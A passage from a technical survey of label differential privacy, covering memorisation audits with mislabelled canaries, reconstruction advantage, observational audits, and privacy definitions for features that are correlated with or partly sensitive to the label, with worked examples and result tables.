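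Label DP gives no such limit because it doesn't protect the features. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new record by finding the most similar training records, so the model contains a copy of the training features. A stranger can extract them and run the simple prediction attack. On CIFAR-10, this could raise the stranger's accuracy from 10% to more than 80%.

Row-level DP gives labels the same guarantee as label DP when the attacker already has the features, and the simple prediction attack works on any accurate model.

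### Measuring memorisation with wrong labels

The bound on advantage covers the worst case, and the Criteo models leaked far less than it allows. To measure how much a given model leaks, an auditor has to separate memorisation from ordinary prediction. Malek and colleagues do this with canaries, which are records they deliberately mislabel.

In one test, the labels of 1,000 training images, called canaries, were changed at random. Suppose one canary is a picture of a cat that now has the label "truck". The attacker must guess whether its label in the training data was "truck" or some other wrong label, say "frog". Nothing in the picture favours either, so an attacker who learns nothing from the model is right half the time. The attacker chooses the label to which the model gives the higher probability, and may abstain if both probabilities are low.

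Label DP limits how often such guesses can be right. A guess of "truck" can be at most e^ε times as likely when the label was "truck" as when it was "frog". If the attacker is right in a share c of the guesses they make, then

ε ≥ ln(c / (1 − c)).

A success rate of 73% implies that ε is at least 1, and a rate of 95% implies that it is at least 2.9. These figures use the bound that Malek and colleagues prove in their appendix. The formula in their main text has an extra "1 −" before the logarithm, apparently a misprint, since pure guessing would imply that ε is at least 1.

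Strictly, each guess should come from a separately trained model. That would have taken about 1,000 training runs, so the paper placed all the canaries in one dataset and treated the guesses as independent. As a check, it trained ten ALIBI models with 100 canaries each. For the most accurate CIFAR-10 setting, these gave an estimated range for ε of 2.7 to 3.6, compared with 2.9 to 4.0 from a single model. The estimates for the other settings also agreed fairly well.

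The table compares the proven ε with the 95% confidence interval for the measured one, at similar levels of accuracy.

| Dataset and approximate accuracy | ALIBI, proven | ALIBI, measured | PATE-FM, proven | PATE-FM, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 94% | 8.0 | 2.9–4.0 | 1.6 | 0.0–0.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 85% | 2.1 | 1.0–2.2 | 0.29 | 0.0–0.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 72% | 1.0 | 0.0–2.2 | 0.18 | 0.0–0.4 |
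| CIFAR-100, 70% | 6.3 | 2.8–3.5 | 715 | 0.4–1.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% | 3.0 | 1.4–2.4 | 16 | 0.2–0.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 31% | 2.0 | 0.6–1.0 | 7.9 | 0.2–0.6 |

Some intervals extend above the proven ε. This doesn't contradict the proof, because only the lower end of an interval is evidence of a leak.

For ALIBI, the measured ε is mostly within a factor of two or three of the proven ε, so the proven bound can't be very loose. For PATE-FM on CIFAR-100, the proven ε of 715 is hundreds of times the measured one. ALIBI memorised far more of the wrong labels on that dataset, even though its proven ε is lower. This is probably because of the voting in PATE-FM, where a wrong label reaches only one teacher and the other teachers usually outvote it.

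The version of ALIBI with Gaussian noise shows a similar but smaller discrepancy. At about 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, its proven ε is more than twice that of the Laplace version, but the measured intervals overlap (2.1–3.2 and 2.9–4.0).

Malek and colleagues nevertheless advise caution about choosing a method based on such tests. The attacker compares only two of the model's outputs, and a cleverer attack might detect much more leakage. A measured ε of 0.4 is only a lower bound on the true value, so it doesn't show that a model with a guarantee of 715 is safe.

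### Reconstruction advantage

Canaries measure how well a model memorizes labels that make no sense. *Auditing Privacy Mechanisms via Label Inference Attacks* instead measures how much a release helps an attacker guess real labels. Its additive reconstruction advantage is the accuracy of the best attacker who sees the release minus the accuracy of the best attacker who sees only the features. Wu, Zhou and colleagues use the same kind of difference.

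For randomised response with two labels, the paper gives an exact formula for each person. Let η be the probability of a positive label given the person's features, and let π = 1 / (1 + e^ε) be the probability of a false report. As *Auditing Privacy Mechanisms via Label Inference Attacks* proves, the advantage is

min(η, 1 − η) − π

if η lies between π and 1 − π, and zero otherwise. At ε = 1, π is about 0.27. The advantage is 23 points for a person with η = 0.5 and 3 points for one with η = 0.3. If an impression has a 1% chance of leading to a purchase, the advantage is zero, because a report of "purchase" raises this chance only to 2.7% and the attacker should still guess "no purchase".

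The formula can give much lower values than the general bound. At ε = 1, the bound allows an advantage of 0.46, but the average advantage on one of the paper's datasets was 0.00095.

An attacker's advantage can be zero even when their beliefs change. The probability they give a label might rise from 1% to 2.7%, which may matter even if their best guess stays the same. The paper therefore adds a multiplicative measure, the change in the logarithm of the odds between the two labels. Label DP keeps this change within ε for every person and every output. With randomised response, the change is exactly ε, up or down.

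Label aggregation does poorly on this second measure. Suppose the data holder publishes the exact share of purchases in random groups of eight impressions. If 1% of impressions lead to a purchase, about 92% of the groups contain no purchase. The published share of zero reveals all eight labels with certainty, so the multiplicative measure is infinite. Larger groups make this less likely, but with billions of groups even a tiny probability exposes many people.

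The paper compared the two approaches on Higgs, a physics dataset with roughly balanced labels, and KDD12, a very unbalanced dataset of advertising clicks. On Higgs, randomised response at ε = 1 and groups of eight gave models of similar quality and had similar additive advantages. But by the multiplicative measure, grouping exposed many records far more than randomised response did, especially on KDD12. Across the range of settings, randomised response was at least as accurate as grouping at the same level of leakage, so giving up the formal guarantee to use plain totals seems to bring no benefit.

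To apply these measures to real data, the auditor has to estimate η, which the paper does with a classifier trained on the true labels. The results are wrong if the attacker knows more about a person than their features show, or if the data holder uses the same labels in several releases. The measures also treat all labels alike, although revealing that all eight people in a group bought nothing is less harmful than revealing that someone made a purchase.

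### Auditing without changing the training data

Kalemaj and colleagues point out practical problems with both kinds of audit. Canaries put wrong labels into the training data, which takes considerable engineering work in a large company and may harm the model. Reconstruction advantage needs the probability of each possible output for each label, which is easy to calculate for randomised response but not for a neural network. It also doesn't yield a lower bound on ε. Their observational audit leaves the training data alone and works as follows:

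1. Train the target model on the real data.
2. Take a separate reference model, trained on other data of the same kind, and use its predicted probabilities to draw an invented label for each record.
3. For each record, toss a coin and show the attacker either the true label or the invented one.
4. Let the attacker use both models to guess which kind of label it is, or abstain.
5. Convert the number of correct guesses into a lower bound on ε with 95% confidence.

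If the reference model is good, the invented labels look like the true ones, so an attacker without the target model is right half the time. If the company regularly retrains on new data, an earlier version of the target model can serve as the reference, and the audit requires no extra training.

The attacker looks for labels to which the target model assigns a much higher probability than the reference model does. Suppose a record comes with the label "dog", to which the target model assigns a probability of 60% and the reference model 25%. The attacker multiplies the difference, 0.35, by (1 − 0.25)² to give more weight to surprising labels. The score of about 0.2 suggests that "dog" was the true training label. The squared factor is useful because the true and invented labels are often the same when the label is unsurprising, and no attacker can then tell which one they have received.

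For CIFAR-10, Kalemaj and colleagues trained the reference model on one half of the training images and the target model on the other half, then ran the audit on 10,000 images. The table gives the measured ε and, in brackets, the model's accuracy.

| CIFAR-10 | No privacy | ε = 10 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised response | 2.13 (91.3%) | 2.02 (91.1%) | 0.43 (60.4%) |
| RRWithPrior, out-of-domain prior | 2.26 (92.1%) | 1.86 (91.5%) | 0.90 (87.9%) |
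| PATE-FM | 2.42 (92.5%) | 2.22 (92.3%) | 0.79 (91.3%) |
| ALIBI | 2.53 (90.1%) | 2.18 (87.1%) | 0.67 (66.9%) |

When PATE-FM went from no privacy to ε = 1, its accuracy fell by about one point, while the measured ε fell by two thirds. The audit therefore doesn't simply measure accuracy, and the result supports the argument that a model can predict labels well without having memorised them.

For Criteo, the reference model came from one day's clicks and the target model from the next day's, and the audit covered 200,000 records.

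| Criteo | No privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 4 | ε = 2 | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised response | 1.37 | 1.29 | 1.22 | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Two-stage training | 1.52 | 1.46 | 1.24 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| PATE | 1.60 | 1.48 | 1.28 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.06 |

A model trained without privacy has a measured ε of only 1.4 to 1.6 on Criteo and 2.1 to 2.5 on CIFAR-10. The audit can barely distinguish ε = 8 or 10 from no protection. A measured ε of 1.3 on Criteo would not indicate strong privacy, because an unprotected model scores almost the same. The figures are more useful for comparing models on the same dataset.

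Part of the reason is that the attacker sees only the finished model. Kalemaj and colleagues instead gave the attacker the randomised labels for a million artificial records, and the measured ε was close to the true ε when the true value was between 1 and 4. To get this result, the attacker had to guess only on the 0.1% of records with the most informative scores. At smaller ε, so few guesses made the estimate too high, and guessing on 1% of the records corrected it.

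The method depends heavily on the reference model. If the labels it invents look false, the attacker can spot them without using the target model, and the audit overstates the leak. The paper's theorem can allow for a known gap between the true label probabilities and the reference model's, but in a test with artificial data, allowing for a gap of one percentage point brought the measured ε down to almost zero. In the experiments on CIFAR-10 and Criteo, Kalemaj and colleagues assume that the gap is zero, reasoning that an attacker can't tell true labels from the predictions of the best model anyone can train. That is plausible for a company that audits its own best model, but an outside auditor with a weaker reference model could mistake that model's errors for leaked labels.

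## Definitions for features that are partly sensitive or depend on the label

Label DP compares datasets that have the same features and differ in one label. In real data, however, features often depend on the label. For example, a patient may have a low blood count because of the illness recorded in the label. If we change the label and keep the blood count, we may be comparing a typical record with one that rarely occurs.

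### Counting what the features reveal

Suppose a person's label y is 0 or 1, and their features x follow a distribution P(x | y) that depends on it. The person releases x unaltered, together with a report s from a randomiser R that satisfies ε-local label DP and uses only the label. The probability of this release is P(x | y) · Pr[R(y) = s], so the ratio between the two labels is

Pr[x, s | 1] / Pr[x, s | 0] = (P(x | 1) / P(x | 0)) × (Pr[R(1) = s] / Pr[R(0) = s]) ≤ e^ε · P(x | 1) / P(x | 0).

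Label DP limits the second factor to e^ε. The first factor, the likelihood ratio of the features, has no general limit. It is infinite if x never occurs with label 0, as with the tax-band column. It can also grow without limit even when every x is possible with both labels. For example, if a hormone level follows bell curves of equal width for the two labels, but one curve is centred higher, the ratio grows exponentially with the level.

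In *LabelDP Leaks Privacy*, Xue, Ye and colleagues give an example with fever patients, where the label is flu or HIV and the feature is the white blood cell count.

| | Low count | Normal count | High count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | 1% | 22% | 77% |
| HIV | 68% | 16% | 16% |

A low count is 68 times as likely with HIV as with flu. If a patient releases the count and reports the illness by randomised response at ε = 1, the output "low count, HIV" is 68 × 2.72 ≈ 185 times as likely with HIV as with flu, which corresponds to ε = 5.2. If the two illnesses are equally common, the low count alone makes an observer 98.6% sure that the patient has HIV. The randomised report then changes this only to 96.2% if it is "flu" or 99.5% if it is "HIV".

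Xue and colleagues conclude that an observer can infer HIV with high confidence however the patient randomises the label, but whether this holds depends on how common HIV is among the patients. If one in 1,000 has it, a low count raises the probability to 6.4%, and a report of "HIV" raises it to 15.6%. The likelihood ratio measures how much the release changes the observer's odds, and the observer may still be far from certain afterwards.

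### Jeffreys divergence and the conflict with accuracy

*On the Pitfalls of Label Differential Privacy* connects this loss to the Jeffreys divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. If P and Q are the distributions of the features for the two labels, it is

J = Σ (P(x) − Q(x)) · ln(P(x) / Q(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible features. J is zero if the features have the same distribution for both labels. It uses averages, whereas ε limits the worst case. In the fever example, the blood count shifts the log odds towards the true illness by an average of 2.57 for HIV patients and 1.24 for flu patients. J is the sum of the two, about 3.8. The randomised label at ε = 1 adds only 0.92, so by this measure the blood count reveals about four times as much about the illness as the report does.

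The paper claims that there is "no free lunch", because label DP gives strong protection exactly where no good classifier exists. When two labels are equally common, a classifier can be right 95% of the time only if some features are at least 19 times as likely with one label as with the other. Anyone who sees those features can be 95% sure of the label, even if the reported label is pure noise. If the likelihood ratio between the labels never exceeds e^0.5 in either direction, no classifier can be right more than about 62% of the time. The paper therefore suggests considering both accuracy and leakage when choosing the public features.

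The paper measures the loss on real data with a non-parametric estimator, which does not assume that the features follow a particular formula. It applies this estimator to large benchmark datasets to show how to reach a desired level of protection. The worst-case ratio is hard to estimate from a sample because it can depend on rare features. For example, in a sample of 100 flu patients, there is a 37% chance that none has a low count, which would make the observed ratio for a low count infinite even though the true ratio is 68.

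The usual reply, as with the simple prediction attack, is that this analysis counts knowledge about the population as leakage. In the fever example, that knowledge comes from clinical research, not from any one patient's label. A version of the paper by Busa-Fekete, Medina and colleagues (2021) also describes the leakage as population-level in its title, *Population Level Privacy Leakage in Binary Classification With Label Noise*.

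The reply is weaker when the release itself reveals a patient's blood count to the observer. A hospital making such a release needs a definition that includes the features in the privacy loss.

### Replacing some records with synthetic ones

*Label Differential Privacy and Private Training Data Release* assumes that features depend on private labels and proposes a mechanism that replaces some training records with synthetic ones. The paper finds that this mechanism gives a much better trade-off between privacy and accuracy than label noise alone, provided that the synthetic data meets the paper's mathematical definition of realistic. Its experiments support the theory.

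A simplified version shows why realism matters for privacy. Suppose flu and HIV are equally common, and a hospital releases each patient's true blood count and illness with probability 1/2. Otherwise, it releases a synthetic record. If the synthetic records follow the true distribution, 34% of them are "low count, HIV". A patient with HIV then produces this record with probability

0.5 × 0.68 + 0.5 × 0.34 = 51%,

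and a patient with flu produces it with probability 0.5 × 0.34 = 17%. The ratio is 3, and it is 3 for every other record too, however strongly the count depends on the illness. This corresponds to ε = 1.1.

If only 3.4% of the synthetic records are "low count, HIV", the ratio rises to 21. If none are, the ratio is infinite, because only a real HIV patient could have produced such a record.

A realistic generator is hard to find. A generator that reproduces the true distribution already contains everything a model could learn from the patients. If the hospital builds the generator from the same patients' records, that step also needs privacy protection.

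### Label DP with conditional features

Sekiguchi, Takagi and colleagues, in *Label Differential Privacy can Release Unexpected Leakage*, study a definition adapted from the 2023 paper. It treats the features as neither secret nor already public. For any two labels y and y′ and any set S of outputs, it requires

Pr[M(X, y) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X′, y′) ∈ S],

where X follows the distribution of features for label y, and X′ the one for label y′. Instead of keeping David's features and changing his income, the definition compares a random person who has one income with a random person who has the other.

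With two labels, an attacker who sees only the output can then guess the label no better than they could under plain randomised response at the same ε. Sekiguchi and colleagues call any success beyond that "unexpected leakage".

This protection requires noise in the features. Publishing only the fever patients' blood counts already gives ε = ln 68 ≈ 4.2, so a hospital that wants ε = 1 must randomise the counts or replace some of them. The hospital also has to know how the features depend on the label. Unlike ordinary differential privacy, which makes no assumption about the distribution, this guarantee holds only for the distribution the hospital assumes.

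Label DP and the definition by Sekiguchi and colleagues protect against different observers. Sekiguchi and colleagues state that their definition is stricter, but the synthetic records with a ratio of 3 are a counterexample. Suppose an observer knows that Carol's count is low and knows which released record replaced hers. That record is "low count, flu" with a probability of 50.25% if she has flu and 0.25% if she has HIV. The ratio is 201, so the same mechanism has ε = 5.3 under label DP.

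The gap can be infinite. Suppose half the people in a survey are women, sex is unrelated to the label, and women report their true label while men report the opposite. A person's report reveals nothing about their label to someone who doesn't know their sex, so the new definition holds at ε = 0, but anyone who knows everyone's sex can work out every label.

In the paper's experiments, label DP usually gave more accurate models than local row-level DP for the same total leakage. But when features and labels were strongly related, local row-level DP did better at ε = 0.1. The true label probabilities for the real breast cancer dataset were unknown, so the researchers asked GPT-4o to estimate them, and the leakage figures for that dataset are therefore rough.

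### A local version for collecting labelled data

Xue and colleagues propose correlation-aware label local DP for an untrusted collector. This definition also compares two labels, each with features that follow from it. But the collector doesn't need the full distribution, only an upper limit ω on how predictable the features are. For each possible report and label, one adds up the probabilities, given that label, of the feature values listed in the report, and ω is the largest sum. In the fever example, ω is 0.77 if a report lists one blood count and 0.99 if it lists two.

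Their method, k heads response, lists all m combinations of a feature value and a label, and each person reports k of them. With k = 1, the report is the person's true combination with probability

(e^ε + ω − 1) / (e^ε + mω − 1),

and every other combination is equally likely. For the fever patients, m = 6 and ω = 0.77, so at ε = 1 the report is correct 39% of the time. Setting ω = 1 gives plain randomised response on the whole record, which satisfies local row-level DP and is correct 35% of the time. Under label DP, the collector would receive every exact blood count and the correct illness 73% of the time.

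The gain over row-level DP is larger when a feature has many values and none is common. In one of the paper's artificial datasets, the feature has 50 equally likely values and there are five labels, so ω = 0.02. At ε = 1, a report is correct 26% of the time, compared with 1.1% under local row-level DP.

However, ω doesn't measure how the features differ between labels. If flu and HIV patients had the same distribution of counts, with 77% of each group having a high count, the count would reveal nothing about the illness. But ω would still be 0.77, and the method would randomise the count for no benefit.

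The collector can estimate ω from older data or from a sample of people who report under local row-level DP. An estimate that is too low weakens the guarantee. If the collector assumes ω = 0.5 and the true value is 0.77, the ratio at ε = 1 can reach 3.6 instead of 2.7.

The paper tested the method on three datasets by training simple classifiers and using them to predict the training labels. With label DP at ε = 0.5, this attack was right more than 70% of the time, and 96% of the time on simulated data about an electricity grid. With the new definition, it was right less than 60% of the time. But the attack does better when the model is more accurate, and the models trained with label DP were generally more accurate. Also, in Adult, one of the three datasets, about 76% of people earn at most 50,000, so an attacker who always guessed this would do about as well as the 70% figure.

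### Features that are partly sensitive

Other definitions let the designer decide which columns to protect, regardless of whether they depend on the label. *Training Differentially Private Ad Prediction Models with Semi-Sensitive Features* (Chua, Cui and colleagues, 2024) defines two datasets as neighbours if they differ only in one record's label, its sensitive features, or both.

The need to protect some features as well as the labels comes from advertising. The network that showed an advertisement knows the website and the time of day, but a useful feature may record that the user once put the product in a basket on the shop's own site. Publishing that feature would let the network track the user across sites, so label DP, which protects only the labels, doesn't suit a dataset that includes it.

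Their method, Hybrid, divides ε between two phases:

1. Ignore the sensitive features, apply randomised response to the labels, and train the parts of the network that don't need the sensitive features.
2. Train the whole network on all the features and true labels with DP-SGD.

The first phase uses 60% of ε, up to a maximum of 3. The table shows how well the models ranked positive examples above negative ones, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Randomised response uses only the public features, while DP-SGD protects every column.

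| | Randomised response | DP-SGD | Hybrid | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases, ε = 1 | 0.806 | 0.817 | 0.825 | 0.841 |
| Purchases, ε = 3 | 0.821 | 0.824 | 0.833 | 0.841 |
| Purchases, ε = 10 | 0.824 | 0.828 | 0.837 | 0.841 |
| Clicks, ε = 1 | 0.778 | 0.787 | 0.781 | 0.806 |
| Clicks, ε = 3 | 0.787 | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.806 |
| Clicks, ε = 10 | 0.788 | 0.792 | 0.797 | 0.806 |

Hybrid is best except for clicks at ε = 1, where dividing a small budget leaves too little for either phase. Randomised response stops improving at large ε because it doesn't use the sensitive columns. Criteo doesn't say what most columns in these datasets mean, so Chua and colleagues chose the sensitive ones arbitrarily. The gain in a real application would depend on how much its public columns help with prediction.

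*Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes* defines feature DP, which is more general. The public part of a record can be any function of it, such as a photograph of a car with the number plate blurred. Neighbouring datasets differ in one record but agree on its public part, so label DP is the special case in which the public part is all the features. If an observer who knows the public part could guess the private part with probability b, seeing the output raises that probability to at most e^ε · b + δ. With negligible δ, a one-in-10,000 chance of guessing a number plate rises to at most about 0.03% at ε = 1 and about 30% at ε = 8.

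Like label DP, feature DP does not limit what the output reveals about who is in the data. An automatic blurring tool may also miss some plates, which then count as public.

The benefit can be large when the public part is informative. In the paper's experiment with an image generator trained on animal faces at ε = 8, treating blurred copies of the images as public reduced FID, a standard distance between generated and real pictures, from 286.7 to 101.9 (lower is better). Making some columns public helped much less on Criteo's advertising data, because the private columns alone gave 74% accuracy and adding the public ones raised it only to 75%.

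A stronger definition, which Chua and colleagues credit to earlier work, lets the observer know which values occur in a column but not which record each belongs to. The bank could then reveal its list of postcodes without revealing where David lives.

### Public labels with private features

Sometimes the label is public and the features are sensitive. *An Adaptive Technique for Neural Network Training with Private Features* (Monir, Fauzan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of users who post product ratings under pseudonyms but want to hide their age, income and ethnicity. In a clinical study, patients may be willing to share how well a treatment worked but not their genetic profile.

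The natural neighbouring datasets have the same labels and differ in one person's features. Because features and labels are dependent, the labels can now reveal information about the features. If a patient's HIV diagnosis is public, an observer can infer a 68% chance of a low blood count, and this definition doesn't prevent that inference.

DP-SGD adds noise to gradients, which depend on both features and labels. Monir and colleagues instead add noise to the output of one layer inside the network, so the true labels remain available for training. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Rao, Hawkins and colleagues, 2026) randomises the probabilities the network assigns to the labels and compares them with the true labels. It reports 83.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 and 88.2% at ε = 4, against 78.4% for the best earlier result at ε = 4.

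These figures need some caution because the paper's privacy definition applies to the randomised probabilities, but updating the network's layers normally uses the private images again, so post-processing alone doesn't extend the guarantee to the trained model. Rao and colleagues also define neighbours by adding or removing a whole record, label included, although their method uses the true labels without noise.

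### The definitions applied to the income table

Row-level DP, where neighboring datasets differ by replacing one record, implies label DP, semi-sensitive DP and public-label DP at the same ε. It also implies the definition with conditional features if people's records are independent. Semi-sensitive DP implies label DP. Label DP and public-label DP don't imply each other, but an algorithm that satisfies label DP at ε₁ and public-label DP at ε₂ has row-level DP at ε₁ + ε₂, because we can replace a record by changing its label and then its features.

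The table applies each definition to the bank's five customers, with the same possible ages and postcodes as before. For semi-sensitive DP, the bank protects postcode and income and treats age and sex as public.

| Definition | What changes in David's row | Neighbours of the bank's table | What the bank may publish exactly | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row-level DP | any column | 4,915 | the number of customers | noise must hide every column |
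| Public-label DP | age, sex and postcode | 2,455 | incomes | incomes are exposed |
| Semi-sensitive DP | postcode and income | 25 | ages and sexes | noise must hide postcodes too |
| Label DP | income | 5 | ages, sexes and postcodes | no limit on what these reveal about income |
| Label DP with conditional features | income, with the other columns redrawn to match | compares distributions, not tables | only columns that reveal nothing about income | the bank must know how the columns depend on income |
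| Correlation-aware label local DP | income, with the other columns redrawn to match | compares distributions, not tables | nothing under k heads response | each customer randomises features as well as income |
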